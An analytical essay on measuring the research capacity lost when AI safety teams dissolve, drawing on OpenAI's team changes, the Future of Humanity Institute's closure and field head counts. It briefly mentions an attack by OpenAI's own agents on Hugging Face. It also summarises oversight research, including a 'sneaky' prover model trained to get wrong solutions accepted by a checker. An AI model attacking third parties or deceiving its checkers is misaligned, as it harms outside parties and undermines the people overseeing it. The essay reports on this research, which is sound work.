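# Estimating the research capacity lost when AI safety teams dissolve

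## What a safety team holds and what it means to dissolve one

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the work happens in small teams inside AI companies, universities, government bodies and charities. These teams sometimes dissolve because an employer reorganises, the leaders quit or a host institution withdraws its support. A team has dissolved when it no longer exists as a unit, whether its members lose their jobs, resign or move to other work for the same employer. Estimating the resulting loss means estimating the change in research capacity, which is the ability to produce research over a stated period.

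Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Two years earlier Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which helped to found the study of risks from advanced AI, closed after the faculty it belonged to decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Counting only the people who lost their jobs with their employer gives a loss of zero for OpenAI and of the entire remaining staff for the institute.

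The order could well be the reverse if judged by research lost. OpenAI called its change a "routine reorganisation", and Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, noted that nobody had revealed where in the company the members went. All seven may now do safety research, or none. The institute said in its closing statement that its alumni would go on working on the same questions in Oxford and elsewhere. This is an interested party's promise rather than a count, but if most of them kept it, a larger share of the research survived the closure than would survive a transfer of seven people to product work. It is also unclear how much safety research the OpenAI team did to begin with. Panda describes its job as keeping the company's models safe and aligned with human values, but Platformer describes it as promoting the company's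 mission, which would mean there was less research to lose.

### The parts of research capacity

A team's capacity has several parts, and they survive a dissolution unequally.

| Part | Does it move with a person? | Can its holders write it down? | Can others rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Yes, if the next job is safety research | Does not apply | Yes, by hiring |
| Team-specific capital | Only if colleagues move together | Hardly | Yes, through long collaboration |
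| Tacit knowledge | Yes | In part at best | Slowly, and best beside someone who has it |
| Research agenda | Yes, if the next employer allows it | Yes | Yes, if somebody wants to |
| Unpublished results | As far as memory and confidentiality terms allow | Yes, if the employer permits | Yes, by repeating the work |
| Maintained code | Only if the owner releases it | The text yes, the understanding of it no | Often more cheaply from scratch |
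| Training of juniors | The mentor moves, the training place does not | Only the course material | Yes, but too late for some of the trainees |

A head count measures researchers' working time. That time moves with the researcher, and it counts as safety capacity only while the new job is safety research. Some of what makes the time productive stays with the employer, above all computing power and access to unreleased models, so a researcher who moves may get less done in the same hours.

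Team-specific capital is skill and shared knowledge that raise output only when particular people work together. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2023), a study of American inventors whose employers went bankrupt, describes it as common knowledge about communication, coordination and solving problems that is hard to write down or transfer to a different group. In a safety team, it would include knowing whose doubts about an experiment justify delaying it for a week, or which colleague can find the fault in a training run. When the team dissolves, each member keeps part of this knowledge, but that part is of little use without the other members.

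Moving the whole group would keep it intact, but Baghai and colleagues give several reasons why that is hard. Few employers can afford to hire a whole group at once, and even fewer can during an industry slump. Members may want to live in different cities, have families who cannot move, or have contracts that bar them from joining a competitor. Among the inventors, the damage was smaller when former collaborators moved to a new employer together or when an industrial firm bought the failed company. The measured effect is moderate. An inventor who had shared every patent with colleagues at the bankrupt firm suffered a fall in later patents six percent larger than one who had shared none. Patents differ from safety research, but the mechanism does not depend on anything peculiar to patents.

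Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders have not written down, or cannot fully write down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that good documentation cannot replace it, and supported this with a case about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the full annotated program, a good deal of written discussion of its design, and a contract under which the first group would advise them.

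The newcomers needed the advice because, in several major cases, they proposed extensions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Their patches would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The original developers saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without such guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

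The original programmers had what Naur calls a theory of the program, and the newcomers lacked it. Someone who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real activity it serves, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to meet a new demand. Meeting a new demand well depends on recognising that it resembles something the program already does, and Naur held that written rules cannot capture that kind of resemblance. He concluded that a program "dies" when the team holding its theory dissolves. A dead program can keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when somebody needs to change it and nobody can do so intelligently.

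This applies to the code that safety teams maintain, such as a suite of tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. The tests will still run and return scores after the team has gone. But models change, and eventually somebody has to decide whether a test still measures what it was built to measure. Naur thought it strictly impossible to recover the theory of a program from documents alone. He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the old program, and perhaps less. If he is right, an archive of a dissolved team's code is worth much less than its size suggests.

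His evidence is thin for so strong a conclusion. He cites a few cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, and doesn't measure how often documents suffice. The compiler case also counts against his conclusion, since the newcomers finished their compiler once they could ask the original developers questions. A few months of overlap, or former members who still answer their email, may save much of what would be lost if a team ended suddenly.

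An agenda (a line of research, with the reasons for pursuing it) is much easier to preserve on paper, but it needs someone with the time and desire to continue it. An agenda is orphaned when nobody continues it even though the work was neither finished nor refuted. A topic can also disappear from a team's publications without being orphaned. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, recounts that the institute moved away from the ethics of human enhancement after about 2010 because other subjects seemed more important, and that it habitually handed mature topics over to others.

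Unpublished results are more easily lost than agendas, because often only the team knows they exist. Typically, these are failed experiments that nobody wrote up. The former members remember that the approach did not work, but the next group to think of it will take months to rediscover this. Where the employer owns the records, former members may not be free to warn anyone.

Training juniors depends on almost everything else in the table. Naur compared learning the theory of a program to learning a musical instrument, because in both cases the newcomer has to practice under the supervision of someone who already has the skill. A mentor who finds another research post can still teach, but may have no trainees there. The loss of training is also the slowest to appear, since the juniors who go untrained would have become productive only some years later.

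### Four kinds of dissolution

Reassignment within the employer appears to be the mildest form of dissolution. Everyone keeps a salary, and the employer keeps their general skill and their knowledge of its systems. Team-specific capital shrinks if the members go to different groups, and what happens to the safety research depends on the new managers. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Google and Meta had also scattered safety and responsibility teams, and that the companies defended the practice by arguing that such work should take place throughout the company rather than in a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions.

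Neither claim is based on measurement. The disagreement is largely about who decides what a reassigned researcher does next. Safety research can shrink to nothing, even if no one resigns, when a product group with a launch date sets the tasks. But if the researcher keeps the old agenda and works more closely with the systems under study, the move may even help the research.

Sometimes a team's leaders resign and the employer then absorbs the rest of the team. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future, far more capable systems under control, ended this way in 2024. A partly similar case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Leaders usually know more of the research agenda than anyone else and have the standing to defend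 it. The people who stay may keep the code and the access to models but lose the person who knew what to do with them. If the leaders start again elsewhere, they may take the agenda with them, but they need new colleagues and tools.

In a mass departure, most of the team leaves the employer within a short time, through resignation or dismissal. The loss depends on whether people stay together or scatter. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* describes how Meta parted with the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, four months after recruiting them as a group. If they continue working together, they will have kept most of what they had built up as a team, while Meta will have lost nearly all of it. If ten people instead resign one by one and join ten different organisations, they keep their working time and individual know-how but lose the rest of what the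 team held.

When an organisation closes, no employer remains to reassign staff or maintain the code. The closure can be gradual. The Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff at its peak. A freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020, and Sandberg writes that the resulting departures had severely reduced the institute before it closed. An estimate based on the staff list on the last day would miss most of the loss.

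The label in a news story or company statement does not reliably show which of these events took place, or whether any did. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Capacity can also fall while a team survives. Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind research laboratory to global affairs, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. A study of only dissolved teams would leave this case out.

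### Loss to the employer, the agenda and the field

Suppose a company dissolves a team of ten researchers who worked on one method for detecting deception by AI models. Six join a rival company to do safety research on other problems, two stay and write product code, and two leave AI for good. The company has lost the safety work of all ten. The detection method has also lost all ten, unless someone outside the team takes it up. The field, meaning safety research wherever it happens, has lost four people's working time, plus whatever the ten could do only as a group.

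If the six instead continue the detection method at the rival, the company's loss is still ten, but the agenda's loss falls to four. The field's loss is four, as before. The dissolution itself is the same in both cases, so whether the team's research "was lost" or "continues elsewhere" depends on whose loss the speaker means. For somebody worried about the safety of that company's next model, the relevant figure is the employer's loss. A charity deciding whether to fund the six has more reason to look at the losses to the agenda and the field.

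How much the field gains from a team's work also depends on how much the team publishes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the small US government unit charged with assessing new AI systems has stopped publishing its research. The government may still benefit from the unit's findings, but researchers elsewhere cannot build on them, so for those researchers the effect resembles that of a dissolved team. Similarly, when a researcher moves from an institute that publishes everything to a company that publishes little, the work continues but less of it reaches the field.

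### Gross loss, net loss and the counterfactual

The gross loss is all the research the team would have done together had it not dissolved. The net loss is the gross loss minus the research that former members do elsewhere and the work of anyone who takes over their tasks. The net loss to the field can be quite small even when the gross loss is a whole team's research.

However, subtracting everyone who found another safety job would understate the loss. Posts are limited, and a former team member who gets one may displace a candidate who would have done the job nearly as well. The field then gains only the difference between the two, plus whatever the displaced candidate contributes elsewhere. Much more of the former member's work offsets the loss when an employer creates a post specially for them, or a funder pays for a new organisation that would not otherwise exist.

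Both kinds of loss are relative to what would have happened if the team had not been dissolved. Assuming that it would have kept the same people and output often overstates the loss. Some members would have left anyway. If the leaders had already resigned, the realistic alternative may have been a weaker team under someone else. A team might also have finished its main project within a year and turned to something less valuable.

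More or better research may get done after a team ends than if it had stayed, which would make the net loss negative. A researcher who spent half the week on internal reviews may be free of them in the next job, and people may drop an agenda they had kept up mainly because it was their team's purpose. The institute's own AI governance group offers some support for this. Sandberg says that it left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and had great success as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg is an insider and warns that his history is not unbiased. The group also left intact and still working, three years before the institute closed. Its success shows that leaving a bad host can help a team that stays together, but it is much weaker evidence about people who scatter when their team ends.

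The share of the lost capacity attributed to the dissolution also depends on the choice of counterfactual. When an employer has frozen hiring for several years and let researchers leave, the team might have kept shrinking even if it had stayed open. Compared with that continued decline, closing the team removes little capacity. The estimated loss is far larger if the comparison is a team that the employer had kept supporting, but most of that loss results from the earlier decision to stop hiring.

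## Head counts: who left, who stayed and where they went

The simplest way to estimate lost research capacity is to count people. OpenAI offers the most material because it has ended several safety teams since 2024 and journalists have followed each case closely. But most published numbers are for people who left the company, and someone who leaves OpenAI may well continue safety research at another employer.

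### Three teams that OpenAI ended

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI far more capable than humans. OpenAI also pledged 20 percent of its computing power, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The team lasted ten months. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024. Leike resigned within days, and by 18 May The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) had reported the end of the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

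The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI spread his colleagues among other teams. In his farewell message, Brundage wrote that the economic research group, which had until recently been part of his team, would move under the company's chief economist. He was also arranging for the new Mission Alignment team to take over some projects. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment 16 months after creating it, so any of those projects still running then needed a third team. Researchers who checked only at the end of 2024 would have counted those projects as saved.

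OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer reported that seven employees were reassigned, while Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes a "six-to-seven-person team". OpenAI has said that they do similar work in their new posts, but it has not named those posts. TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor, which is misleading for anyone adding up head counts, because Superalignment did technical research and Mission Alignment may have done little research of any kind.

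OpenAI treats other teams the same way. In November 2026 it disbanded its robotics team and said it wanted to speed up the work, not abandon it. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that the researchers joined the core research group and that the applied and hardware staff joined the product organisation. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020 and started again in 2024. Breaking up a team and reassigning its members is therefore weak evidence by itself that the company has lost interest in the subject. OpenAI also disclosed more about the robotics team than about Mission Alignment, since it named the departments that received the staff.

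### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

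TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in OpenAI's existing teams now each take responsibility for one kind of risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of self-improving AI systems. According to CTech, the company describes the change as integrating safety more deeply into model development.

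People still do the Preparedness team's work, but the team may well have ended as a unit with its own leader and shared tasks. Whether that unit survives is what matters for team-specific capital. Outsiders could settle this if they knew whether anyone still leads the specialists as one group, and whether the biology and cybersecurity specialists still check one another's findings. A head count isn't enough, because the same number of people could be doing the work either way.

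The dispute also affects any list of dissolved teams compiled from public sources. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states the dissolution as fact in an AI-written summary. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) is more careful. ETV Bharat's page has the denial in its headline, above a picture captioned "OpenAI Shuts Down AI Risk Team". Whether Preparedness is included in the list could depend on which page the compiler finds. It would be safer to mark the case as disputed and calculate any total both with and without it.

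### Departures that make the news

Journalists mostly report the departures of leaders. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed four people who had recently left safety-related posts at OpenAI: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Such a list helps in judging how stable the management is, but it is a poor measure of research capacity because a team can outlast its leader and ordinary researchers often leave without press coverage.

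Preparedness had already lost one leader and continued operating. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023, and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research role in 2024. OpenAI also hired Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic, so counting OpenAI's departures without its arrivals would overstate how much capacity the company has lost.

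A company can also lose safety researchers without dissolving a team. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives their side of the dispute. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. It also said that it continues to invest in methods for monitoring what its models are doing, a subject on which Korbak had pressed the company. If so, that research continues at OpenAI with three fewer people. OpenAI has published no roster, so it is unknown what share of the staff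 working on it they made up.

Headlines can also misstate a person's position. David Robinson resigned later that autumn, and Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* calls him the head of OpenAI's safety department. This seems to conflict with the company's statement in August that Jain was head of safety. Anyone tracking departures should check each person's actual work before estimating how much research capacity left with them.

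### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known estimate of OpenAI's losses comes from Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and about 16 of them remained, which means about 14, or 47 percent, had left. Kokotajlo said the people who left were "individually giving up" and had not coordinated with each other.

Kokotajlo knew the people involved, and no better count has appeared. OpenAI gave no figure in its comment to Fortune. But Kokotajlo had left four months before the interview, so he can't have seen the later departures from inside. Both of his numbers are also approximate, which matters a lot for a group this small. If each could be off by three, the share who left could be anywhere from 30 percent (8 of 27) to 61 percent (20 of 33).

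It is also unclear who belonged in the group. Kokotajlo counted people working on "issues related to AGI safety", which could include governance staff or researchers who spent part of their time on it. He distinguished them from people working on the safety of OpenAI's current models, but some research serves both purposes. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models. A stricter or looser definition could easily change the starting figure by more than three.

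Even if this count were exact, it would measure only OpenAI's loss, because Kokotajlo did not say where the 14 went. The other 16 stayed at OpenAI but may not have continued with safety research. Some former Superalignment members were allowed to work on similar projects in their new teams, but "similar" could mean anything from the same experiments to a loosely related product feature.

The end of Superalignment does not explain all 14 departures. Kokotajlo described a slow exodus throughout 2024, and he had left before OpenAI dissolved the team. The dissolution may have led some people to leave. Others may have resigned for the same reasons as Sutskever and Leike, in which case they would have left even if the team had continued under a new leader. Some turnover is also normal at any AI company, and Kokotajlo gave no figures for earlier years or other departments to show how unusual a 47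 percent loss was.

### Following people one by one

Following each team member individually solves most of these problems. This requires a list of names, a rule for deciding what counts as safety research, and time.

The first step is to list the team's members at a date well before the dissolution, because people who see trouble coming leave early. Suppose a team has ten members in January. Three leave in the spring, and the employer dissolves the team in June. A year later, six of the seven who stayed are doing safety research, and so is one of the three who left early. The continuation rate is 86 percent (6 of 7) based on the roster from the team's last day, but 70 percent (7 of 10) based on the January roster. Archived staff pages, author lists and company announcements can help reconstruct the earlier roster.

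The researcher then records what each person is doing 6, 12 and 24 months after the dissolution. The record should include the person's topic and roughly what share of their time goes to safety, as well as their employer, because someone can join a company with a large safety department and work on something else. The continuation rate at each date is the number of people still doing safety research divided by the number on the original roster. The time shares are used later to convert the count into researcher-years.

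Some people will be impossible to trace. Leaving them out would bias the result, because people who publish are easier to find and more likely to be doing research. A better method is to calculate the rate twice, first assuming that all the missing people stopped doing research and then that they all continued. The true rate lies between the two results, provided that the other entries are correct.

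The count also needs a comparison group, because people leave safety research even when their team survives. If 70 percent of a dissolved team are still in safety research after a year, compared with 85 percent of a similar team that stayed open, the dissolution accounts for a drop of about 15 percentage points rather than 30. Similar teams are hard to find in such a small field, but even a rough comparison is better than implicitly assuming that everyone would have stayed.

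Fortune's article names enough people for a partial trial. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman lists eight who had left OpenAI by August 2024: co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Public announcements and research paper author lists show where seven of the ten were about a year later.

| Person | About a year after leaving OpenAI | Still in safety research? |
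|---|---|---|
| Leike | Alignment research at Anthropic | Yes |
| Uesato, Burns, Kirchner | Co-authors of alignment papers from Anthropic | Yes |
| Markov | Works at Anthropic, topic not established | Unclear |
| Schulman | Thinking Machines Lab, after about six months at Anthropic | Unclear |
| Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded | Depends on the definition |
| Wu, Bills, Burda | Not established | Unknown |

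The continuation rate is 40 percent if only the clear cases count, and 100 percent if everyone who has not demonstrably stopped is included. This range is too wide to support a claim that most of the capacity survived or that most of it disappeared. Narrowing it would take little effort, since emailing the six people whose status is unclear might be enough if they replied.

Better records would not settle whether Sutskever is still doing safety research. His company's stated purpose is to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Somebody who thinks that safety and capability research are inseparable at that level would count him as continuing, while a stricter observer would want to see published safety results. The same disagreement arises over advocacy and policy work. 莊 reports in *OpenAI再失一名元老！* that Brundage and Steven Adler, who had worked on assessing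 dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, founded a non-profit that presses AI companies to meet high safety standards. Whether this counts as research depends on a rule that the researcher must write down before looking anybody up.

Goldman named these ten people because they had left, so the list excludes the 16 who stayed, and not all ten belonged to Superalignment. They are also fairly prominent, which makes them easier to trace and probably gave them a better choice of research jobs. A rate calculated from them may therefore be too high for an ordinary member of a dissolved team.

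Still, the trial shows where people went and whom they worked with, which Kokotajlo's totals could not. All four clear cases went to Anthropic, and Leike co-authored some of their papers. 莊 adds that Andrea Vallone, who had worked at OpenAI on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI at the end of 2025. Part of the group therefore appears to have reunited under its former leader, and some of its team-specific capital may have survived, although this does not reduce OpenAI's own loss. The continuation rate would be the same if the four had gone to four different employers, which is a good reason to record each person's collaborators as well.

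### Why one follow-up is too few

Joshua Achiam's case shows how quickly an entry can go out of date. OpenAI made him chief futurist when it disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, and a check in March would have found all seven team members still at OpenAI. According to 莊, Achiam announced on 8 July that he was leaving, with 24 July as his last day. He had been at OpenAI for nine years and in the new post for less than six months.

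Both checks would also have required deciding whether his job as chief futurist was safety research. He studied the risks and benefits of AI's rise and worked with the company's head of global affairs on government regulation. On leaving, he said that he could go on contributing to AGI safety from outside the leading laboratories. An intention can't count as continuation until there is work to record, so his entry at six months should probably be "unclear". Mission Alignment has the most exact head count of the three teams, but the press has not named its other members, so its continuation rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 100 percent.

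Schulman's moves also show that the count depends on when it is taken. He joined Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and left about six months later, so he would count as continuing at five months and be an unclear case at twelve. Job changes are common in the industry, and an early count can also overstate losses. Someone who takes a few months off after resigning will look like a loss at six months but may be back in research at twelve.

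### Counting the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates head counts for the field as a whole. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, where one FTE is one full-time worker or the same amount of part-time work. His totals were about 600 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones, mainly in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures, which gave growth of 21 percent a year.

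McAleese found the organisations using web searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the size of each group. He explained his method when readers asked and corrected several mistakes they pointed out. His count is a reasonable first approximation of the field's size, but it is much less useful for measuring losses.

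The technical table lists only three organisations as closed, all in 2024. McAleese counts 10 FTEs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 10 at the Future of Humanity Institute and 5 at the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU). Together they make up 25 of the 645 FTEs in the original total, or about 4 percent.

This figure does not measure the capacity that dissolutions removed. In 2024 MIRI gave up most of its technical research and turned to advocacy, but it did not close, and it appears again in McAleese's non-technical table with 5 FTEs. Sam Bowman, who led the NYU group, went to Anthropic, which has its own row of 40 FTEs. If former members of the three organisations are now counted in other rows, the field has lost fewer than 25 people. The table has no information about individuals, so it can't show whether this has happened.

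McAleese's model omits losses inside surviving organisations because it uses a single FTE figure for each organisation in every year since its founding. He puts OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15, and the model applies that number to 2016, 2023 and 2025 alike. The roughly 14 departures that Kokotajlo counted do not appear, although they exceed the figure for either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. The non-technical table has no column for closures, so it would not show the end of a governance team even if the whole organisation had shut.

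The assumption of constant size also affects the growth rate. The curve rises when somebody founds an organisation and can fall only when McAleese records a closure. It therefore measures the founding of organisations, weighted by their current size, and can't show a team shrinking from 30 people to 16. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on extreme risks from AI in 2015, but the model's estimate for that year is about 50. McAleese agreed that his number was too high and attributed the error to the assumption of constant size.

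The head counts also contain ordinary errors, some as large as the losses being estimated. McAleese's edition on the Effective Altruism Forum lists 70 organisations and gives 68 as active, but its table marks three as closed. The table also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and its rows add up to 649 FTEs, not the stated total of 645. The later edition on LessWrong lists Apart Research once, with 30 FTEs, and gives a total of 629 FTEs, of which 604 are active. It still gives the number of organisations as 70, but its table has 69 rows.

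Estimates for individual organisations can be further off. McAleese put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10, but one of its members estimated that it had about 18 technical FTEs. That difference is larger than the whole NYU group and almost as large as MIRI's entry. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence suggested that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks of very advanced AI, which would reduce its entry by about 19.

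If these errors were the same every year, they would cancel out when one year's count is subtracted from the next, but the method keeps changing. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he dropped this assumption and added organisations that he had previously missed. A reader noticed that his figures for past years kept going up, and suggested that the latest count might still be too low by 50 to 100 percent. A loss of 25 FTEs is far too small to detect by comparing two such counts. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

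### Growth does not show that a loss was made good

At 21 percent a year, a field of 604 technical FTEs adds about 127 in the next twelve months, which would make up for the 25 FTEs in the closed organisations in about ten weeks. This partly justifies not worrying much about dissolutions, since a loss of this size is unlikely to stop a rapidly growing field from growing.

However, it compares the field after the closures with the field before them, rather than with the size the field would have reached without them. Suppose that 600 people would become 726 within a year through ordinary growth, whatever happened to the closed teams. If 25 more people had stayed in research, there would be 751, so the field is 25 people smaller than it would have been even though it has grown.

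New researchers make up for a loss only if they would not have joined the field without the closure. A closure may free grant money to pay for a new group, or lead someone to start one to fill the gap. To show that a closure had this effect, a researcher would need the funder's records or the founders' account of why they began. The total number of people in the field is not enough, because it would rise whether or not the closure was the reason they joined.

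The newcomers may also work on something else. McAleese places MIRI in a category called agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. The three other organisations in that category have 8 FTEs between them, so MIRI's withdrawal removed 10 of the 18 FTEs he lists there, or 56 percent. Most of the field's growth has been in other areas, above all in experimental work on current language models. People who think agent foundations had little chance of success will regard this as a sensible shift, but those who consider it essential will not count new researchers in other areas as replacements for the ten who stopped.

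## Publication and code records before and after a team ends

Papers and code are better evidence of how much research people get done than a head count, which can only show that they still have safety research jobs. Papers and code carry names and dates, and outsiders can look them up years later, even if the employer never published a roster. But papers appear months after the work behind them, and a good deal of work is never published.

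### Following the employer, the authors or the topic

The quickest method is to count the safety papers that an employer publishes before and after a team ends. Most papers list their authors' affiliations, so this takes little more than a careful search. However, the count measures only the employer's loss, so it excludes work that former members do elsewhere. Papers by new recruits in another safety group can also keep the total steady even if the employer stops publishing on the old team's subject.

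Tracking the team's former authors wherever they now work gives a closer estimate of the field's loss. It takes longer because people change employers more than once and those with common names are easily confused. This method also counts every safety paper former members write, even if it is unrelated to the team's work, and misses papers by other people who have taken up that work.

Only a search by topic, regardless of author, can reveal that nobody is pursuing a research agenda any more. It is also the most subjective method, since someone has to decide how broad the topic is and whether a paper that cites the old work continues it or merely mentions it.

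The methods can produce three different results for the same event. In the earlier example, ten researchers worked on one method for detecting deception, and six of them moved to a rival and took up other safety problems. The employer's papers on the subject stop, more than half of the researchers keep publishing safety research, and no one works on the detection method unless an outsider adopts it. These results are consistent, but reporting only one could make the dissolution look harmless or disastrous.

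### Setting up the comparison

The list of authors has to be final before anyone looks at the later papers, because otherwise it is easy to remember the people who went on to publish and forget the rest. If no roster exists, author lists from the team's papers are a reasonable starting point, but they can include helpers from other groups and omit members who built tools or ran internal tests.

The periods compared before and after a team dissolves should be equally long, and the earlier one should end before people began leaving. The later one should start some time after the dissolution, because the first papers to appear will report work that the old team had already done.

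Credit for joint papers needs a rule too. Full counting gives every author one paper, while fractional counting gives each of *n* authors 1/*n* of a paper. Suppose a researcher wrote two papers with one colleague in the year before the dissolution, then joined a large laboratory and became one of twenty authors on each of five papers. Their count rises from 2 to 5 under full counting but falls from 1 to 0.25 under fractional counting. Neither method is quite right, since authors rarely contribute equally, but a result that reverses between the two is very little evidence about the person's output.

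A search limited to the preprint server arXiv would miss part of the record. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, publishes substantial research reports as web posts. The count should include posts and technical reports that contain new results. A post, a preprint and a conference paper about the same work should count as one item, dated by its first appearance.

Finally, as with head counts, the former members need a comparison group of authors with similar records whose teams survived. Economists use much the same design to study how a scientist's death affects co-authors. Suppose the former members' output falls from 12 papers a year to 7, while the comparison group's rises from 10 to 13. If the former members' output had grown at the same rate as the comparison group's, they would have published 15.6 papers a year. The shortfall is therefore 8.6 papers a year, rather than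 the 5 that a simple before-and-after comparison gives.

Anthropic hired several people who left OpenAI. If Anthropic's alignment researchers are used as a comparison group for OpenAI's, the work of those hires would raise the group's output and exaggerate the loss.

### Superalignment's last papers

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ended in May 2024 when its leaders resigned, shows why the gap matters. Four papers are enough for a trial. The earliest, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), examines how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems existed, the team used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

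They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is how far the strong model gets from the weak supervisor's score towards the score it would reach with correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after weak supervision − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the strong model scores 70 after learning from it, and the same model scores 80 with correct labels, the share of the gap recovered is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. None of the methods worked consistently in every setting, and the team presented them as proofs of concept.

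*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) is a paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to something a person can recognise. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4's internal activity.

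The other two papers were about helping people check a model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write criticisms of code. (Nat McAleese is not the McAleese who counted the field's researchers.) For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a helpful model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, and a "sneaky" version to get wrong solutions accepted. As training went on, people under time pressure became better at checking the helpful model's solutions.

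| Subject | First public | Compared with the team's end | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
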